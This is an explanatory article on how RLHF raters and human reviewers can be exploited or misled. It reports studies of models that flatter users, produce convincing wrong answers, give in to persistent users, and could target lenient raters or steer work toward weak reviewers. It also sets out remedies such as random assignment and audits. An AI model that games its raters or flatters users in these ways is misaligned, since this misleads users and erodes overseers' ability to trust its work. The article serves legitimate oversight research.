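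There is evidence that some real users approve of harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over a personal decision. In one example, a chatbot confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

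Users seemed to approve mainly when they hadn't noticed any harm. Ratings were above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that conflicted with their values. Many of those users expressed regret.

The comparison is observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a better reply. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and people who seek reassurance may give higher ratings whatever the chatbot tells them. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, well below the 2% in the therapy experiment, though a vulnerable person is not necessarily gameable.

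Even if users reward such behaviour, a reward model may not pass it on. Sharma and colleagues designed 360 prompts to invite harmful replies of this kind. They then had a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. The replies it chose were about as harmful as replies picked at random, so it neither reproduced nor corrected for the preference found in users' ratings.

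In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. A reward model predicted whether a reply would get a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. When the developers gave this prediction a large weight in training, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also produced repetitive, affectionate sign-offs. These work on users in general, so this is pool-wide exploitation. The study shows that training can find what real users like, which is much easier than finding out which users like something harmful.

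### Paid raters are usually strangers

Williams and colleagues raise the most serious objection to applying their own results to paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it to exploit the rater pool as a whole, for example by giving the kind of convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found.

OpenAI's contractors, for example, judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. A prompt may show that its author is gullible, but it contains no information about the contractor who later rates the answers. If that contractor belongs to the easily pleased tenth in the opening example, his or her choices are only counted as part of the 27.5% average.

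No published study appears to show a model targeting individual paid raters. This may be because it doesn't happen, but outsiders could hardly detect it, since developers rarely publish their raters' identities or individual records. A developer with those records could test whether a model could tell which raters are lenient by trying to predict, from each prompt alone, how lenient its rater is. If the predictions are no better than guessing, there is probably little for a model to learn in training. Better predictions would mean that the prompts contain a cue a model could use, even if nobody intended to include one.

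The objection is weaker when raters write the prompts themselves, when the model has stored information about them, or when the subject or language of a prompt affects who judges it.

### Raters who talk to the model

Williams and colleagues point out the first of these exceptions. In Anthropic's early RLHF research, crowdworkers talked with the model and chose between its replies.

Language models can infer a good deal about people from what they write. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models inferred personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. A single question may be enough to prompt a guess. *DAIQ* (2025) audited models that infer people's demographic traits from their questions. They did so about equally often across six subject areas, although models differed greatly. Some of the guesses followed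 gender stereotypes about professions, so a model may be confident about a person and still be wrong.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave the conversations to two models and asked them to infer each student's political views. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. When a model had inferred a student's views accurately, its explanations of political topics reflected those views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

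Knowing a rater's politics or gender is useful for targeting only if it helps predict what that rater will approve. It may not help much, since in Ghafouri and colleagues' data such traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, though the same may not be true of leniency.

How a person reacts to disagreement is a more promising cue. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied cases in which a model accepts a claim it should correct or qualify. In existing human preference datasets, they found that people preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user had seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. They also tested 14 models on messages from fictional users, and the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

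These two findings fit the second premise well. A visible cue predicts which answers people will prefer, and models behave differently when they see it. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these human preferences, so they could not show that the preferences caused the behavior. Models could also have learned to placate stubborn people from ordinary human writing, where it is common.

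### What memory adds

Many chatbots now store notes about their users, as the therapy chatbot did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such notes by putting a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

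A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to how the profile fitted the message, not just to having one. The effect of the right profile shrank by nearly half when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the profile from the message.

Jain and colleagues got similar results with real users' data. They turned each student's conversations into a memory profile and asked models for personal advice on a standard set of problems. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Some of the increase may have little to do with knowing the user, because invented conversations also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable.

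Evidence about memory in actual products is less clear. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and concluded that they may increase sycophancy. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

To show that a model targets people who are easier to please, researchers would have to find that a profile increases its agreement more for those people than for others. Neither Jain nor Bhattacharjee and their colleagues sorted users in that way. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) comes closer, with a test of manipulation aimed at people in vulnerable situations, such as distress. The 15 models it covers varied widely. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed customers in about 1–2% of cases under every condition, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in over 90% of cases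 under some conditions. These rates show that a model can have plenty of information about a person's weaknesses and rarely use it, but they don't show whether human ratings taught any of the models to push customers.

### Subject and language as clues

A model doesn't have to identify a rater if it can tell which group the rater belongs to. Suppose a developer sends prompts in Portuguese to a small team of Portuguese speakers who happen to be lenient. The model could then tell from the prompt's language that a lenient rater will judge the answer, even if the developer has removed every name. Similarly, if physicians rate answers to medical questions and non-specialist contractors rate everything else, a model could learn to be careful only with medical questions.

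Groups of raters can differ substantially in how often they prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, with Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. They looked at conversations in which a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, it was more agreeable 2.3 points less often than it was less agreeable. A developer who combined the two datasets could inadvertently teach a model to agree with one style of prompt and push back on the other. The two projects also used different prompts and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

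Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that predicted users' thumbs up partly from the type of conversation. Users gave different proportions of positive ratings to romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a reward model could predict a rating without assessing the answer. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Meta considered these reward models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

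A model that recognises a popular subject can't always use it to earn more reward. If every answer in a romantic role-play gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when training compares two answers to the same prompt. The bonus has an effect when training compares answers across different conversations, as in the therapy experiment, or when the model can steer a conversation towards a more popular subject. Otherwise, the model gains only if the subject changes which answer people prefer, as it seems to do for moral claims in Chatbot Arena.

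How people write could also be a clue to how much they know. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user was described as having little education or being a non-native English speaker. The differences were smaller on science questions, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant.

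Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters may be partly responsible. People who know less about a topic may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, which would teach a model to give worse answers to people who resemble them. This would work like the opening example, with education as the cue. But models could also have learned prejudice against such people from the text they were trained on. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user, and refusing to answer seems unlikely to please them.

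These models are long out of date, and few people begin a question by describing their schooling. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a more natural cue. They translated real writing requests from Chinese into English of varying quality and tested 34 openly available models on a sample of 5,000. They rated several aspects of each prompt's fluency, such as vocabulary and organisation, on a four-point scale. A one-point improvement in any aspect raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but poorly organised prompts tended to get poorly organised answers.

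The effect is small, and it may have nothing to do with who rated the training data. A disorganised request gives a model less usable information, and imitating the user's style could explain some of the rest. Records of the original ratings would help settle this. If less fluent raters were no more likely than others to approve poor answers, their ratings are unlikely to have taught the models to give poor answers to people who write as those raters do.

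## Errors that most raters share

A model can get higher ratings by exploiting mistakes that nearly all raters make, even without information about who will rate its answers. If made-up statistics persuade most raters, training will favour answers that contain them. Removing the worst rater would then help very little, because most of the others make the same mistake.

### When most of the raters get worse

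Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF and compared how well people judged the models' answers before and after this training. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, not enough time to read the whole passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

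One version of the reading model got its reward from a model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from a model of public preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after its training, although its accuracy hardly improved. False approvals rose steeply, and the table gives their rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

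| Training reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, public preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

A few gullible raters could not have produced increases this large. Suppose all the raters in the first row started at 41.0% and judged equally many answers. A rater's own rate could then rise by at most 59 points, which would mean approving every wrong answer, so at least 41% of the raters would have had to approve more wrong answers to raise the average to 65.1%.

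The last column also supports this. It shows how many raters' overall error rates rose, counting wrong rejections as well as false approvals, and nine of the ten programmers' rates did. Some may have got much worse than others, though, and with only ten programmers the average increase was barely statistically significant.

Raters worked about as hard on the trained model's output as on the untrained model's. The readers used their full three minutes with both. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

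Their comments suggest what went wrong. The reading model invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsense. After training, its evidence looked relevant and its arguments were less likely to switch sides halfway through. The trained model's programs were harder to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of them. One program passed every test that raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its fault was easy to find.

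### Was the training realistic?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the training code. Their article for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 482. According to a fuller version of the critique, GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages used in training no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model was given none of the passage, so the reading model's reward could not depend on finding the right answer. The reading model usually had no way to find it either, so it could learn only to sound right.

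Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used public preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise as accuracy fell. A model could still become more convincing without becoming less accurate, and they did not repeat the tests with people.

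The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

The version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum, includes a reply from the original researchers, who point out that popular training software often shortens texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and they still describe the deception as unintended.

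Whoever is right about the training, real people approved the misleading arguments, and most of them judged less accurately than before. The study is good evidence that raters share weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that models will learn to exploit them when RLHF is run competently. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products.

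### How a preference for agreement spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let *r* be the learned reward. Then:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*

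Cov is the covariance over the answers that the starting model would give, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Beta (*β*) is the strength of optimisation, which is greater when developers let the model move further from its starting point. *Z* is the average of exp(*βr*) over the same answers. It is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction. Sycophancy rises if agreement tends to go with high reward in the starting model's answers, and falls if it tends to go with low reward.

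When *β* is small, this is approximately:

change ≈ *β* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here *p* is the share of answers that agreed before training. If a model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher on average, a *β* of 1 should raise the rate by about 8 percentage points, to 28%. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 points higher, the full formula gives 29%, or 65% with a *β* of 4. A model that never endorsed false beliefs before training would not change, because *p* would be zero. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can affect the rate more than the average rewards do.

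The tilt in the reward comes from the raters, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging this quantity over all such pairs:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

*P* is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices and there is enough data, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. The bias can be negative even when raters favor the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth they choose an excellent correction 95% of the time. The bias is then about −0.11, and light training would make the model less sycophantic.

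The bias depends on the pool's average choices, so a weakness shared by most raters can produce the same bias as a stronger weakness in a few. If every rater chooses the agreeing answer 54.5% of the time, its reward lead is about 0.18. The average and the lead are the same if nine-tenths of the raters are indifferent and the rest choose the agreeing answer 95% of the time. Removing the most agreeable tenth of raters would eliminate the bias in the second pool but would not change it in the first.

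Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophantic answers. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on that 30–40% and decreased on the rest.

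The paper also proposes a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the penalty is:

(1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, there is no penalty. In the example with a constant lead of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the model still agrees 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty should therefore change the other effects of training as little as possible.

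They have not trained a model this way. A developer would need a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a belief. The developer would also have to know that the belief is false, since penalising all agreement would penalise agreement with users who are right. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The penalty also would not remove any sycophancy that the starting model had.

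### Rating answers to one's own questions

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. They might also hold the same false belief and choose the answer that matches it. If raters often choose answers for this second reason, it should matter who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when people rate answers to their own prompts than when someone else rates them.

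Suppose a tenth of people hold a certain misconception. They choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. Someone who writes a prompt expressing the misconception presumably holds it. If the people who write such prompts also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons and its reward is about 1.4 higher than the other answer's. If randomly chosen strangers rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins only 35% of comparisons and its reward is about 0.6 lower.

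Separating authors from raters works here because the misconception is rare. If nine-tenths of people held it, separate raters would still choose the answer that agrees with it 75% of the time.

The paper does not test this conjecture. If it is right, it applies to a lot of existing feedback, since ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own messages and Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts. It also makes weak raters harder to distinguish from shared weaknesses, because anyone can be a poor judge of answers about their own mistaken beliefs and still judge answers to other people's questions well.

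### What OpenAI's testers noticed

OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the clearest case of user feedback contributing to this problem in a real product. The update included user feedback, better use of memory and fresher information, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

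The expert testers who had doubts about the model did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in its tone and style. Evaluation scores generally looked good, as did the user trial, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably have given the same result, because the trial measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault, flattery, made it likeable. The useful warning came from a few specialists who knew OpenAI's written standards for how its models should behave. The trial's result doesn't prove that nearly all users preferred the flattery, because OpenAI has published only a general description of the trial, and a very enthusiastic minority could have raised the average.

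In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when user trials look good. Its report on GPT-5 describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models.

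### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

Models still give in to users who keep arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was certain of something false and made a new argument for it at every turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false belief as its own view, without qualification.

Of the four commercial models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed least often and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often. On 100 questions that assumed a false fact, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and 65% by the 25th. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 51% and 97%. Both models collapsed less often on questions built on a stereotype, with final rates of 20% and 62%. The rates for false facts include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the right answer even at the start.

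Ignorance explains few of the other collapses. Tang and colleagues analysed collapses where they could read the model's reasoning, and in 50–89% of them the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the 12th turn, although its reasoning described agreement as a lie.

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these figures don't measure how often people encounter sycophancy. They also don't show that human ratings caused it. The researchers tested a small open model, Olmo 3, before and after the later stages of its training. On stereotypes, the early version collapsed in 8% of conversations and the two later versions in 44% and 62%. But the early version mostly repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of training.

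People may want only so much sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions about things like investments and gifts, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it. When the experimenters made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, which showed no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

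Even the standard chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from its advice and allowed for its bias. This is evidence against the idea that raters will reward any amount of flattery. They may still share a taste for a moderate amount, perhaps about as much as models already provide. The decisions were standard economics problems, and people may want more validation when they talk to a chatbot about their own lives.

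### Checking that ends in agreement

Raters can share bad checking habits as well as a preference for agreement. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

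GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those grew less. Many took a lack of contradiction as support, including one who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

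Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The topics were also very hard for non-experts. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The participants barely differed in accuracy. The standard deviation was 4 to 6 percentage points, about what would be expected by chance over 48 questions if they were all equally accurate. In the main statistical model of participants' confidence in the right answer, the variation between questions was about three times the variation between participants. The physicians in HealthBench showed a similar pattern. A pool that mixed surgeons with novices would presumably vary more.

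Deferring to a model can look like good oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people with access to a chatbot did better on difficult questions than either people or the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, people were most accurate when they did not consult the chatbot, and less accurate the longer they talked to it. They had probably answered what they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers on the rest. This strategy catches errors only where the person already knows the answer, which will happen less often as models improve. A reviewer who accepts everything from a model that is right 99% of the time is 99% accurate but catches none of its errors.

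GPT-4 is old, and the researchers tried only simple aids. They do not take their results as evidence against more elaborate methods such as debate.

### The faults that training leaves behind

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training on human approval leaves a model with the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. The model learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers penalise, but not the ones they miss. The paper focuses on AI agents that do safety research, because developers may rely on that research when deciding whether the next model is safe.

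Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious faults, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 50 of the 100 faults. If training removes 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, 5 obvious faults and 45 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers now catch only about 9 of these 50, so their catch rate has dropped from 50% to 18%.

The number of faults they miss has also dropped, from 50 to 41, so concentration does not necessarily make an agent's work more dangerous. Concentration becomes dangerous if developers keep trusting the old catch rate, or if training replaces obvious faults with subtle ones, as may have happened in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

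Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents with the same training may repeat an error across many papers. They can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer.

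The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and it acknowledges that many errors in current models are still fairly easy to catch. It proposes a test of the claim in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error most reviewers miss.

### Which problem does a pool have?

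A pool can have both a weak rater and a shared weakness. In the earlier pool of ten, replacing the weak reviewer with a careful one cuts the false approval rate from 17% to 10%. Now suppose a model's faults become more convincing, so that the careful reviewers' rates rise from 10% to 34%, about as much as in the first row of the results table above, and the weak reviewer approves everything. The pool's rate is then about 41%, and replacing the weak reviewer lowers it only to 34%.

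The two diagnoses differ mainly in where a developer should spend money. If a few people cause most of the false approvals, the developer should find them, then retrain them, replace them or give their verdicts less weight. Hiding information about who is judging also helps. These measures do little about a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and neither does adding raters, since most of them will make it too. Irving makes the same distinction for debate, where enough sampling can overcome random errors but systematic ones require different questions.

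Shared weaknesses call for changes to the task. A developer can give raters more time, better tools and simpler questions, and have someone other than the author of a prompt rate the answers. Training can also use evidence that doesn't depend on raters' impressions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Bowkis and colleagues expect better-trained judges and structured discussion to help, but probably not enough. They see more promise in breaking hard judgements into easier ones, or in training on easier tasks and learning to predict what carries over to harder ones, though neither method is ready.

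Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority can reduce individual errors but make shared ones worse, because it may remove the few raters who notice them. OpenAI's uneasy testers noticed such an error before the GPT-4o launch.

To find out which problem is larger, a developer could have many raters judge the same set of outputs with known faults. If the same people keep missing faults that others catch, selecting raters more carefully will help. If nearly everyone misses the same faults, the developer needs to change the question, the tools or the source of the reward. The reading, research and medical studies point mostly to shared difficulties, but their raters were screened or fairly similar to one another. A large commercial pool that includes people who answer at random could produce very different results.

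## Random assignment, rotation and audits

A developer who knows that some reviewers miss far more than others can limit the damage without changing the approval rule. Random assignment stops an AI system from choosing its reviewer. Rotation moves reviewers on before they get too used to what they are reviewing. Audits test reviewers on known faults to find out who misses them.

### Random assignment

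In the earlier pool of ten reviewers, random assignment cuts the share of faulty outputs that get through from 80% to 17%. It cannot cut the share further, because the weak reviewer still reviews a tenth of the outputs.

Purely random assignment also ignores expertise. A change to encryption code should go to somebody who understands encryption, but a submitter can try to exploit any rule for matching work to people. Academic conferences have the same problem. Their software gives every pairing of a reviewer and a paper a similarity score, based partly on the reviewer's publications and partly on "bids", in which reviewers say which papers they want to review. It then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, point out that a reviewer can bid for a friend's paper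 in return for a favour, or for a rival's paper to reject it.

Their remedy is to cap the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The software chooses probabilities instead of fixed pairings:

maximise the sum of *S* × *F* over all pairings, with every *F* no greater than *q*

Here *S* is the similarity score, *F* is the probability that the reviewer gets the paper, and *q* is the cap. Every paper must get its full number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers. A random draw then turns the probabilities into an assignment that meets both requirements. If a paper needs three reviewers and the cap is 50%, at least six people must have a chance of getting that paper.

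Jecmen and colleagues tested the cap on data from the 2018 ICLR conference, which had 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. They simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match to a paper never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding dishonestly. Even the reviewer with the hundredth-best match had more than a one-in-four chance of getting the paper this way. With a 50% cap, no one's chance exceeded 50%, and the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity.

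A 50% cap would be much weaker than full randomness in the pool of ten. If a submitter could push its chance of getting the weak reviewer up to the cap, 45% of its faulty outputs would get through on a single approval (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%), and about 9% would get through with a majority of three. Because the cap applies to each draw separately, a submitter that gets a new draw after every rejection would have an 87.5% chance of meeting the weak reviewer at least once in three draws. A developer who uses a cap therefore also needs to limit resubmission.

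### What the cap costs

Losing 9% of the similarity score may not make reviews 9% worse, because the score is only a guess at who will review a paper well. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on review quality at two events that had used capped assignment. One was a privacy workshop with 95 papers and a cap of 50%. The other was AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, where the organisers used a cap of 52% to assign 8,450 papers to senior reviewers.

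The random draws produced some pairings that the usual method would not have made, which let the researchers estimate what other caps would have done. They gave more weight to reviews whose pairings were more likely under the alternative cap than in the actual draw. If the alternative would certainly have made a pairing and the actual draw had a 50% chance of making it, that review counted double. Some pairings had no chance of occurring in the actual draw, so the researchers had to estimate a range for those.

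At the workshop, reviewers would have reported about the same expertise with no cap. At AAAI, caps of 60% or more would have raised reported expertise slightly. These results are encouraging, but reviewers rated their own knowledge, and a reviewer can know a subject well and still miss a fault. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a study of collusion among reviewers, estimates that capped assignment lowers assignment quality by 5–15%, which is closer to the loss in similarity scores.

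A cap can also leave most of the probability on a few people. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) proposes spreading it more widely by replacing *F* in the sum with a function that rises more slowly as *F* grows. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used *F* − 0.1*F*² in 2024 and 2025, so the last bit of probability given to a paper's highest-scoring reviewer adds only 80% as much to the sum as the first bit. A second reviewer whose score is more than 80% of the highest therefore gets some chance of the paper, if workloads allow.

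*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers. A loose cap of 90% lowered the similarity score by only 0.1%, but gave each paper an average of about five possible reviewers for four places. The paper's own method gave each paper about 27 possible reviewers and lowered the score by 2.6%.

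In the same comparison, a loose cap left 86 cases in which two people had bid for each other's papers and got them, as many as with no cap. Cui and colleagues' method reduced this to one by penalising such swaps directly. It also cut the number of past co-authors reviewing the same paper from 163 to 21. AI review pools could use a similar rule to keep close colleagues off the same committee, since they may share blind spots. Jecmen and colleagues found that keeping members of small groups apart did not reduce the similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers, at least when they drew the groups at random.

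### Steering a random draw

Matching by expertise gives an AI system some influence over who rates its work. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* cites research showing that authors can change a paper's similarity to a chosen reviewer by changing its text. An AI agent writes the outputs it submits, and often their summaries too. If the assignment software uses that text, training could favour wording that sends work to lenient raters, even if the agent knows nothing about them. A developer could reduce this risk by matching on information the agent doesn't control, such as which part of a program it was asked to change.

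Random assignment also requires more than one available reviewer. If a programmer supervises a coding agent alone, every review goes to that programmer, even if they miss many errors. Random assignment also does nothing more to protect an output once a weak reviewer has been assigned to it. Jecmen and colleagues say that their method does not stop reviewers who are assigned each other's papers from agreeing to exchange favourable reviews.

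Random assignment also makes reviewers easier to compare. If everybody gets a similar mix of work, a reviewer who approves far more than the others is probably more lenient and not receiving better outputs. Matching work to reviewers by expertise weakens this comparison, because specialists then see different work.

### Rotation

Rotation limits how long a person reviews the same agent, project or kind of output. This should reduce habituation. It also makes reviewers harder to exploit, because an agent may have learned from a month of approvals what one person overlooks, but it has to start again with the next.

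Financial auditing uses rotation for a similar reason. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down from that role after five years. A new partner is less likely to trust the company's managers out of habit, but also knows less about its business.

The evidence on fatigue supports short shifts. Replacing reviewers partway through a session in Anthropic's test might have prevented the fall in their catch rate. But even early in the session, they let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so rotation cannot make up for a task that fresh reviewers do badly.

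A short break may not reverse habituation that builds up over months. Yu and colleagues found that GitHub reviewers approved more of coding agents' work as they gained experience, and they recommend that no single reviewer take too large a share of it. In their data, 52 of the 400 reviewers had each done 50 or more reviews. They also suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, next to records of faults that people found later.

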